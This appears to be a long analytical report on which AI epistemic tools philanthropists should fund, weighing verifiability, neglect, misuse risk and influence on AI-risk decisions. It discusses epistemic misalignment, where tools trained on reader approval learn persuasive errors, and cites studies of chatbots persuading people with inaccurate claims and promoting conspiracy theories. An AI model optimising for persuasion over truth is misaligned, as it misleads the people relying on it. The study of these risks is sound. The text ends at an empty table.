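Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their main evidence is a test that all three worked on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model credits for each paper, plus computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering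 without help, but the original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

METR's evaluations in November 2026 support the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

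There is clearly a gap, but it is less clear that it is growing. Two rejected papers are too few to show a trend, and newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly, which should show whether the gap is growing. Even if it is, a funder couldn't choose on that basis alone, because a growing gap would make the hard-to-check tools both more neglected and harder to improve.

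### The money in AI forecasting

Coefficient Giving faced this choice within a single $8–10 million call for proposals. The call had one part on forecasting and another on "sound reasoning", which covered fact-checkers, argument analysers and tests of how well models reason. Coefficient Giving expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It was more confident about forecasting and expected to fund more projects there, though it said this might change.

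Yet in the same call, Coefficient Giving predicted that general models might match superforecasters before 2030 even without special training in forecasting. A funder who believes that has less reason to pay for accuracy. Partly in line with this, Coefficient Giving required a strong case for any new accuracy benchmark and also wanted tools that explain forecasts or break a vague question into measurable parts.

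On 25 February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which became inactive on 30 March. It gave no reason in either notice, so the closure isn't evidence that it thought the market had taken over. The closure may have hurt the sound-reasoning projects more, since they had fewer commercial backers to turn to.

By July, founders of forecasting start-ups were describing large trading profits. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that one founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the whole market rises. Alexander believes these self-reported results, but founders whose systems lost money had less reason to tell him about it.

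Alexander asked the first founder whether he could do it again, and the founder said no. His AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Competition like this will continue to push traders to improve their systems, but also gives them a reason to keep their best forecasts secret. The public benefits only if somebody sells or publishes the forecasts, as FutureSearch does.

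Investors are also putting money into the businesses around prediction markets. AlleyWatch's *EDGE Markets Raises $29.2M to Solve the Capital Constraint Blocking Institutional Traders* (2026) describes a company that wants to help large traders avoid leaving money idle in accounts at different exchanges. The company raised about three times as much as Coefficient Giving had planned to spend on its entire call. These investments show how much money there is around questions that people can bet on, though none of them are in AI forecasting itself.

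A philanthropist who paid for another general forecasting system would probably gain little time. Alexander estimated in July that ordinary chatbots were 9 to 12 months behind the best specialised forecasters, and in November that the gap was about six months. If the later estimate is right, everyone with a chatbot will soon have today's best forecasting accuracy, and people who can't wait can already buy it from a start-up.

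### Forecasts the market leaves out

80,000 Hours notes that a technology can be worth more to society than its customers will pay for it. Several kinds of forecast fit that description:

- **Conditional forecasts.** A prediction market that asks what will happen if a law passes has to refund everyone if it doesn't pass. Alexander adds that such questions attract fewer customers than sports betting.
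- **Causal forecasts.** A market can't pay out on what would have happened under a different policy.
- **Distant events.** Few people want to tie up their money until 2060.
- **AI progress.** Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. It did.

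AI forecasters don't need a market, so FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic can already offer conditional forecasts, but there isn't good evidence that these forecasts are accurate. The lack of evidence is worse for causal and long-range forecasts, so the conflict between measurable and neglected work also exists within forecasting.

Questions about AI progress may be an exception, because many resolve within months. A funder could pay for a large set of practice questions about new models and find out within a year whether forecasters had improved. Coefficient Giving's call included a similar idea, tools that automatically write and resolve questions for training AI forecasters, though the questions were not specifically about AI.

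### Pleasing answers that nobody can check

The case for neglected tools assumes that effort makes them better. Forethought warns that it could make them worse, through undetected epistemic misalignment.

Suppose an argument-mapping tool drafts several analyses of a policy, no program can check them, and readers choose the most convincing one. One draft in ten contains a serious error but is more persuasive than any sound draft. If the tool writes one draft, readers get a misleading analysis 10% of the time. If it writes ten, they choose a misleading one about 65% of the time, and with thirty, about 96%. Extra computing power therefore makes readers more likely to be misled, whereas in the earlier arithmetic it produced more correct answers because a program could recognise them. Training the tool on readers' choices would make this worse, because it would learn to write persuasive errors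 more often.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Readers' satisfaction may be a decent sign of a tool's quality until someone trains the tool to satisfy them.

Forethought's most extreme example concerns digital minds. A persuasive tool might mislead people about consciousness, leading them to hand the future over to AI systems that aren't conscious or to mistreat systems that are. They might never discover the mistake.

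The danger differs a lot between tools. Forethought compares three kinds of work:

| Work | Main concern | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Few serious problems with checking answers, at least for events that happen soon | Better data, such as models trained only on text from before a certain date |
| Tracking misinformation | Trust lock-in: a tool that wins trust early stays dominant without deserving it | Early work on open tools that outsiders can audit |
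| Conceptual research | Epistemic misalignment | Training methods that there is some reason to expect will lead to the truth |

Forethought thinks investors probably already want to fund forecasting, and that an impressive track record will help it spread. It worries that people might adopt conceptual research tools too easily, before anyone can reliably tell whether they help. Very long-range forecasts share some of the problems of conceptual research.

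One possible solution is to have AI systems judge the tools, but then somebody has to check the judges. Forethought points out that small errors in the first systems might grow as each generation trains the next.

These risks are a stronger argument against optimising a neglected tool intensively than against building it. Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful just by relying on the underlying model's general good sense. The lack of known answers becomes a serious problem when developers try to make the tools excellent. It therefore seems reasonably safe to build a simple argument mapper now, provided it shows its premises and has not been trained on readers' approval.

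### Scoring the six tools

How someone combines the two criteria can matter as much as what they believe about the tools. The scores in this table are illustrative and run from 1 to 5, where higher is better on both criteria.

| Tool | Verifiability | Neglectedness | Sum | Product | Sum, verifiability doubled | Sum, neglectedness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
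| Research synthesis | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Fact-checking | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Argument mapping | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Negotiation support | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Consensus-finding | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Adding the scores gives four tools the same total, 6. Multiplying them puts fact-checking first, because it has no very low score. Forecasting comes first if verifiability counts double, and argument mapping comes first if neglectedness does. Three people could therefore agree on every score in the first two columns but recommend different tools because they combine the scores differently.

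Multiplying the time gained by the chance of use is probably closest to how the criteria work in practice, because funding a tool achieves nothing if nobody uses it or if it would have arrived just as soon without the funding.

But the products depend on where the scale starts. If the scores ran from 0 to 4 instead, every tool would lose a point on each criterion. The order of the sums would stay the same, but forecasting's product would fall to 4 × 0 = 0, tying it with research synthesis, which it beat on the original scale. A 5 for neglectedness also doesn't mean that a funder gains five times as many months as with a 1. For a real decision, it would be better to estimate the months and the chance of use directly.

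The table also rates each tool as a whole, which hides some of the best options. Conditional forecasts might score 4 for verifiability, because anyone can check them if the condition is met, and 3 for neglectedness, because companies sell them but hardly anyone has tested them. The product of these scores is 12, higher than any in the table. A funder may do better by looking for neglected, checkable parts of each tool than by choosing among the six tools.

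### Paying for better tests

Funding methods for testing the hard-to-check tools can also ease the trade-off. A good test makes a neglected tool easier to improve and may persuade companies to improve it. Coefficient Giving hoped that public, regularly updated results would start a "race to the top" among AI developers. 80,000 Hours also recommends designing benchmarks for abilities that help people make decisions.

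Several of the tests in Coefficient Giving's call don't require anyone to know the right answer to the hard question itself:

- **Flattery.** Ask a model to judge the same argument for a user who supports the conclusion and for one who opposes it. The verdict shouldn't change.
- **Honest explanations.** If a model says it rejected a study because the sample was small, give it a version with a large sample and see whether it changes its mind.
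- **Consistency.** Check whether its probabilities obey the laws of probability. For example, "a treaty and an election next year" can't be more likely than "a treaty next year".
- **Informing people.** Find out how much better informed people are after using the tool. This one does need questions with known answers.

The first three tests are easy to run, but passing them isn't enough, because they are better at identifying bad tools than good ones. For example, a model that rejected every argument would be unaffected by flattery, but it would also be useless.

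Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call "shadow evaluation", which comes closer to measuring quality. The agent is given a question that researchers have already spent months on, and it can't look up their findings. Somebody could test an argument mapper the same way by giving it a policy question that a team of experts has analysed in work they haven't yet published.

However, each review takes an expert days, which is why the study covered only two papers. The authors also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Blind peer review avoids that bias but is still unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a major AI conference had two committees review the same papers. The results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again.

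AI reviewers might reduce the cost. The agents in the study submitted their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none were accepted. The reviews raised many of the problems the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. So AI may already be useful for finding faults in open-ended work, even when it can't fix them. METR's result on philosophical arguments is a reason not to rely on AI reviewers alone.

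Publishing what the system did, as well as its grade, makes a small study more informative. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends releasing logs, recording every human intervention and reporting costs. According to the logs for the two rejected papers, both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their credits unspent, even though their papers didn't meet their own standard. That suggests poor judgement about when to stop, which a score of 1 or 2 out of 6 wouldn't have revealed.

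If developers train argument mappers to pass a popular public test, the tools may learn the test's quirks, and a misleading tool could then score well and look trustworthy. Testers can reduce this danger by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often. Shadow evaluations have an advantage here because each new unpublished paper supplies a fresh question.

Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money concentrate on public testing, which may cost less than building the tools. It also recommends starting early on data that takes human time to collect, such as records of what experienced people consider a wise decision. More AI labour may not speed up that work much. People probably also have to design the tests for now, since METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI designed for them.

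## How the tools compare in potential for misuse

A tool that passes every public test of accuracy can still help someone cheat, threaten or mislead others. How much this should count against accelerating the tool depends on who would gain from misusing it, whether the victims could notice, and whether giving everyone the same tool would remove the misuser's advantage.

### Are most bad decisions mistakes?

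80,000 Hours is fairly optimistic about the risk of misuse because it guesses that people with truly malicious aims are rare, and that most harmful decisions, such as polluting a river or starting an unnecessary war, come from failures of fact-checking, prediction or negotiation. If so, tools that correct these failures should prevent more harm than they cause. The guide also cites Eric Drexler's idea that people will be more willing to cooperate if they expect AI to make resources abundant.

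A few malicious users can do enough damage to outweigh a tool's benefits. Suppose 100 organisations get a new tool. Of these, 95 mean well and each use it to avoid 1 unit of harm, while five are malicious and each use it to do 10 units of extra harm. The tool then prevents 95 units and causes 50. But if the malicious five could each do 20 units, the tool would cause 100 and do slightly more harm than good. 80,000 Hours accepts that the balance will differ between tools, and names an illegitimate seizure of power as the extreme case.

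People can also do harm without malice or error. A factory owner may know what waste does to a river and dump it there anyway to save money. Traders, election campaigns and companies bargaining with customers mostly want to win, and better tools can help them win at other people's expense. The optimistic argument is therefore most convincing for disasters that nobody in power wants, such as an AI takeover, and much less convincing where one side's gain is the other's loss.

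### What makes chatbots persuasive

The best evidence on misuse concerns persuasion, the main danger with argument tools. A map that lists the premises on both sides is fairly safe, but similar software could explain the argument in a way that subtly favours one side.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest study, which appeared in *Science*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a particular position. The average set-up shifted opinions by 9.4 points out of 100, compared with a control group. Some changes to the models made a clear difference:

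| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

A model writes at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picks the one it predicts will persuade best. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so safeguards in the large companies' products won't stop a determined propagandist.

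The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and they became less accurate as a result. When told to focus on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

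But the inaccuracy seems to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

In a newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people can persuade as well as AI. They compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, all of whom could win cash prizes.

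| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The last row suggests that the AI wins mostly by supplying more material. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

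Listeners' suspicion that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

Five to ten months later, though, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation probably does little lasting damage, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. Unlike the study's participants, they aren't paid to discuss politics for 14 minutes, so real campaigns may have less effect per conversation but involve many more conversations.

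Small shifts in voters' preferences can decide elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### Can AI mislead people as easily as it informs them?

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposed comparing how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. A tool that could persuade people only of true things would be hard to misuse. He cited a test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods.

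Newer results are less reassuring. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a model that argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. Dividing the shift towards disbelief by the shift towards belief gives a rough version of Finnveden's measure:

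| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 0.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 0.9 |

GPT-4o was not consistently better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them, and its standard safeguards made little difference. But instructing it to be accurate cut its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost intact. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore choose to build tools that favour the truth.

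A model can mislead with accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This is partly why GPT-4o raised belief by 4.6 points even when it was instructed to be accurate. A fact-checker that examines one claim at a time would miss this selective use of facts.

After the first experiment, another AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and people ended up believing the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. Debunking also cut the share who would post online in favour of their theory by 24 percentage points, while none of the models that promoted the theories raised it by more than 9. The posts were hypothetical, but this is some reason to think that false beliefs from chatbots would spread less easily than corrections.

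People are better protected from bad AI advice when they already know the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When it disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong. The gap was about 17 points among people who had been 90% confident in their answer, but only about 1 point among those who had been 50% confident, so the people who most needed advice were the least able to tell whether it was good.

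### Forecasting: private advantages and better planners

A forecast is often most valuable to someone when nobody else has it. A trader with a better forecasting system profits from people who can't tell they are trading against it. Competition gradually removes this kind of advantage, as the founder who made $2 million on Kalshi discovered.

The advantage from better tools may last longer outside markets. Forethought worries that epistemic power could become concentrated, because whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political influence and use these to stay ahead.

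Wide access to forecasting tools could make conflict less likely. In an earlier example of a disputed territory, no deal satisfied both A and B because they disagreed about A's chance of winning a war. A public forecast that both trusted could make a deal possible. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope trusted forecasting systems could align expectations in this way. But if A alone had the system, it could choose the best moment to attack, and B might never learn why A was so confident. Sharing the software also wouldn't help much if A's forecasts relied on secret intelligence.

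80,000 Hours raises a different worry, that better forecasting could strengthen AI planning. Here the threat comes from the AI system itself. A planner has to predict what would follow from each possible action, so the conditional and causal forecasts that decision-makers most need would also help a planner most. Finnveden is more positive. He suspects that it is safer for AI to improve at understanding the world than at building new technologies, provided people can use what the AI understands. 80,000 Hours offers no experimental evidence for the link to planning, so the worry deserves some weight but probably doesn't outweigh forecasting's benefits.

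### Negotiation: weaker agents, cliques and threats

People may not notice when they have the weaker negotiator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to trade and how they wanted to bargain. AI agents then haggled for them over real belongings. The company ran four versions of the market. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that in two of them each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Opus 4.5. Participants didn't know this at first.

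VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* describes an experiment with 69 employees. Sellers with Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less, on deals that averaged a little over $20. People with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. The sums were small, but a similar percentage of a salary or rent would matter a lot.

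*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found the same pattern in simulated sales, where larger versions of the Qwen model got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Giving everyone an equally strong agent would remove this advantage, but a free basic agent for customers wouldn't be enough if companies could pay for better ones.

Wide access is less helpful against small groups that coordinate at the public's expense. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help such groups gain and keep power. 80,000 Hours cites Vitalik Buterin's point that the world can benefit when everyone coordinates with everyone, but can lose when only some people get better at it. For example, four companies could use a negotiation tool to agree on weak safety standards, and the people at risk might never learn of the talks. But easier coordination might help the public more, because four companies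 can already meet in a room and millions of citizens can't. Neither source offers evidence on which effect is larger.

Commitment tools, which bind their users to a future action, are the most worrying. They could let states credibly promise to keep a treaty, but they could also make threats credible. Suppose a company threatens a price war unless its rival pays it 3 units. The war would cost the rival 5 units and the company 2, so the rival doesn't believe the threat and pays nothing. If the company hands the decision to an AI system that will start the war unless the rival pays, and that the company can't overrule, the rival does better to pay 3 than to lose 5.

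The rival could use the same kind of tool to commit itself never to pay. If both sides commit at once, the war happens and both lose. Victims always notice a threat, because it wouldn't work otherwise. Wide access makes matters worse by giving everyone a reason to commit first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also fear that humanity could lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them.

### Fact-checking and consensus-finding: trust in whoever runs the tool

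80,000 Hours considers fact-checkers relatively safe to build in terms of dangerous AI capabilities, but control of a widely trusted one would be valuable. Forethought describes two ways an undeserving checker could become dominant through trust lock-in. Someone with an agenda could build a checker that only appears neutral, or a mediocre checker could get established early, then praise itself and disparage its rivals. Forethought thinks the first is more harmful and the second more likely.

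Automation may increase the danger. Building a good checker currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can do most of the development, anyone with enough computing power could build an impressive one.

Jones and colleagues' experiments show how a good record can make later deception easier. People had four conversations with an AI adviser, then a fifth about a question they had answered correctly and confidently. In that last conversation, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

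| The adviser's first four answers | Persuaded at the end, if people learned the right answers as they went | Persuaded at the end, if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad adviser only when they got feedback. Otherwise they trusted both advisers about equally (38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). Most users of a fact-checker get little feedback, because they consult it about things they don't know. But the 67% figure is worrying even where people can check. A dishonest checker could earn trust with thousands of accurate verdicts on minor claims, then mislead people about the few that matter to its owner.

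Consensus-finding tools also depend on an honest operator, who chooses the question, the participants and the rule for picking a winner. In the earlier example of 12 people with views on licensing AI developers, the winning statement depended on the rule. An operator could try several rules in private and announce only the result they prefer. Giving everyone a copy of the software wouldn't prevent this, because a government consultation has only one official result. Publishing the code, opinions and votes would help much more, since opponents could repeat the process.

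Someone could also use a research synthesis tool to mislead with true statements, by choosing inclusion rules that leave out inconvenient studies. This is easier to expose than most misuse, because a critic can ask for the rules and run the search again.

### Which remedies would help

**Wide access** works best against advantages in trading and bargaining. Finnveden wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Wide access protects against persuasion only if listeners hear from both sides' chatbots. Carro and colleagues found that people became more accurate after two AI debaters argued with each other, but not after talking to a single AI adviser. When a campaign messages voters privately, its opponents aren't in the conversation. Equal access also leaves power with the companies that supply the models,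 since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

Open auditing is the most promising protection against trust lock-in. Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves, so that people who disagree about whether to trust it have a record to consult. Finnveden suggests checking whether an AI tells different audiences contradictory things, and whether people answer questions about a subject worse after discussing it with the AI. The second test could catch a tool that misleads people with true statements.

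**Builders with suitable incentives** are harder to find. Forethought prefers organisations that serve the public good over those that depend on profit, engagement or political influence, but few of the former can afford the computing power. Good incentives can also change, for example if a trusted non-profit runs out of money and sells its tool. Relying on the builder's motives without audits would therefore be unwise.

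Forethought also argues that people who fear lock-in shouldn't hold back from building early tools, because some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway. That seems right for fact-checking, provided the early tool is open to inspection.

Simple warnings can help protect people from AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that developers or users can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present one-sided information. The warning cut the AI's effect on political opinions by about 48%, without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. The study didn't test whether warnings also make people resist accurate corrections, which would make the warnings less useful.

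The table ranks the tools from greatest to least potential for misuse. The order is a judgement that gives most weight to harms that are hard to notice or undo and that wide access wouldn't prevent. Argument mapping ranks below fact-checking, even though the evidence of harm is stronger for argument mapping, because the effects of persuasion fade, and warnings, corrections and opposing arguments all reduce them.

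| Tool | Who would gain from misuse | Could victims notice? | Would wide access remove the advantage? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negotiation support | People with stronger agents, cliques, extortionists | Threats yes, bad deals and secret pacts often not | For bad deals mostly; for threats it could make things worse | Moderate for bad deals, weak for cliques and threats |
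| 2. Fact-checking | Whoever controls a trusted checker | Rarely, without feedback | Only if rival checkers are available | Moderate that a good record aids deception, weak for lock-in |
| 3. Argument mapping | Campaigns, propagandists, AI suppliers | Rarely | Only if listeners hear both sides | Strong for persuasive chatbots, indirect for maps |
| 4. Forecasting | Traders, states, possibly AI systems that plan | Often not | In markets mostly, in conflict partly, for AI planning no | Moderate for markets, weak for conflict and planning |
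| 5. Consensus-finding | Whoever runs the process | Only if the operator publishes the data | No, but open records would help | Weak |
| 6. Research synthesis | Sponsors who want a particular conclusion | Yes, if they can see the inclusion rules | Mostly, because critics can repeat the search | Weak and indirect |

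## Which tools would change decisions about AI risk

To reduce the danger from AI, an AI tool has to change what a fairly small number of people do, mainly executives at AI companies, government officials and funders of safety work. A tool could be accurate, hard to misuse and popular without changing what they do. Whether it can influence their decisions depends on why they don't already make better ones. They may not know enough, or they may look at the same facts and disagree about what follows. They may also understand the danger and still gain by taking the risk, because other people would suffer most of the harm.

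### Three decisions and what stands in the way

| Decision | Main obstacle | Tools that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a company releases a new model | Ignorance of what the model makes possible and how well the safeguards work, plus commercial pressure | Forecasting, research synthesis |
| Whether companies agree on limits to AI capability | Conflicting interests, plus disagreement about the danger | Negotiation support, argument mapping |
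| Whether states agree to slow down | Conflicting interests and distrust | Negotiation support, then consensus-finding to build public support |

Before releasing a model, a company has to estimate how much it would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how far the safeguards would reduce that help. Nobody can look up the answers, so a good forecast could change the decision. But delaying an important model could be very expensive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 at around $65 billion a year.

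A hypothetical example shows when a better forecast would help. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company 10 units, while a serious accident would cost the company 100 units and everyone else 900. The company would lose on average from the release only if the chance of an accident is above 10% (0.1 × 100 = 10). If everyone's losses count, the release is a mistake at any chance above 1% (0.01 × 1,000 = 10).

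- If the real chance is 20% but the company believes it is 5%, an accurate forecast would stop the release.
- If the real chance is 5% and the company knows it, the company will release the model anyway, and a forecasting tool won't change that.

In the second case, something has to change what the company gains or loses, such as a law that makes it pay for other people's losses. (The example ignores the benefits to the model's users, which would raise the 1% threshold.)

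Agreements between companies face the AI race problem described earlier, where each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone. A negotiation tool could search for terms that every company accepts, including a shared measure of capability. But a company that puts the danger at 0.1% will see little reason to give anything up. It may first need to find out, perhaps with an argument-mapping tool, which test result would change its mind.

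States have the same problem on a larger scale, with no court to enforce the terms. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that his movement, which is concerned about AI risk, had recently put its money and energy into a US-China treaty to slow AI down. The treaty would rely on cryptographic checks of what data centres are doing. None of the six tools can supply those checks, so even an excellent AI mediator would solve only part of the problem.

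### Are the risks mostly mistakes?

Lukas Finnveden thinks ignorance is the bigger obstacle. He attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors" by powerful people who underestimate the risk. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he takes the same view of human extinction in general. Hardly anyone with power wants extinction, and he strongly suspects that the rest could stop the few who do.

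The opposing view is that the obstacle is bad incentives, which better information won't remove. Alexander points out that governments already adopt policies that no honest, well-informed expert supports. He asks why one more expert opposing them should matter just because it is an AI. Incentives can also affect what people believe, since an executive whose career depends on winning a race has a strong motive to think the race is safe.

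Finnveden accepts part of this. He says political and self-serving motives distort people's beliefs today and won't disappear on their own, but he hopes people often choose the truth when someone presents it clearly enough.

His argument is strongest for an AI takeover, because the people who cause one would lose everything along with everyone else. In the release example, this would raise the company's own loss from 100 units to 1,000, so it would want to stop at the same point as everyone else. In many smaller disasters, the company would bear only part of the loss. Even with a takeover, a company may keep racing if it expects its rivals to cause the disaster anyway. Better beliefs would then give the companies a reason to negotiate, but they would still need to reach a deal to stop racing.

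### Do forecasts change anyone's mind?

If ignorance is the main obstacle to good decisions, accurate forecasts should already have improved some important ones. In 2026, supporters and critics of forecasting argued publicly about whether this had happened.

The dispute began when a former top-ranked forecaster on one popular platform called forecasting overrated and urged philanthropists to stop funding it. The critic estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had spent nearly $100 million on it. The critic couldn't find a case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, while supporters of malaria charities can point to about 200,000 lives saved. The critic thinks forecasting's supporters started with a tool they enjoyed using and then looked for problems it might solve.

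The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the benefit is confidential. The institute says its work has informed AI companies' policies on increasing their models' capabilities, and that it has advised senior US national security officials. Its best public example is more modest. Forecasters in an earlier tournament predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and the results showed that people's disagreements about AI's effects weren't about benchmark scores. Coefficient Giving told the institute that this had helped inspire a call for better benchmarks, and the call cites the tournament. The institute also notes that major reports for policymakers, such as the International AI Safety Report, cite its research.

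Some readers answered that influence can be harmful. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Anyone who thinks that estimate is far too low would expect such advice to weaken a company's safety policy.

People who have sold or taught forecasting inside organisations gave a more discouraging account. One founded two forecasting companies that have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks over twenty years. Clients left because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, but none left because the predictions weren't accurate enough. The ignored results included strikingly accurate forecasts of launch dates and budget overruns. Acting on the forecasts would have required someone to admit a mistake or give up some control.

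A former UK Treasury adviser said that officials who check a minister's papers often send back a briefing with a percentage in it because it is too technical. The adviser added that many senior officials don't know which risks they should be looking at, so they want help choosing the questions more than they want precise answers.

Both practitioners want funders to pay for the kind of work they do, but their accounts fit the public evidence, which shows that influential people read and cite forecasts. The benchmark call is a plausible case of a forecast partly affecting a decision, but that decision was only about grants. No public case shows a forecast stopping a dangerous release or improving a government's AI policy. The confidential cases may be better, but outsiders can't judge them. The closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund doesn't settle whether forecasts change decisions,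 because it is unexplained.

As a remedy, the founder of the two companies suggests that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. This would also produce evidence about whether they act on forecasts. For example, a company could promise to delay a model if forecasters see more than a 5% chance that it would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. If the forecast were 8%, anyone who knew about the promise could see whether the company kept it.

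AI forecasters will remove some of the practical obstacles. The institute's head expects them to make forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and to let policy researchers upload confidential documents, which decision-makers have said is especially important. But lower prices won't make it easier for managers to accept forecasts that contradict what they want to do.

The process of making a forecast may be more useful than the resulting probability. Harford argues that planning exercises are valuable partly because experts and decision-makers have to think through the possibilities together. The former Treasury adviser thinks the benefit comes when two people discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. If so, software that collects both people's probabilities and identifies the crux of their disagreement might change more decisions than a slightly more accurate forecaster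 would. But this is the view of a few experienced people, and nobody has yet compared the two approaches.

### How well have people forecast AI?

Wilson reports that AI forecasters are now roughly as good as professionals on general questions. Decisions about AI risk, however, need good forecasts of AI itself. Todd scored the predictions that he, AI experts, superforecasters and company leaders had made over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

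Some of the forecasts in the table come from a large panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. One comes from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how very fast progress might unfold.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
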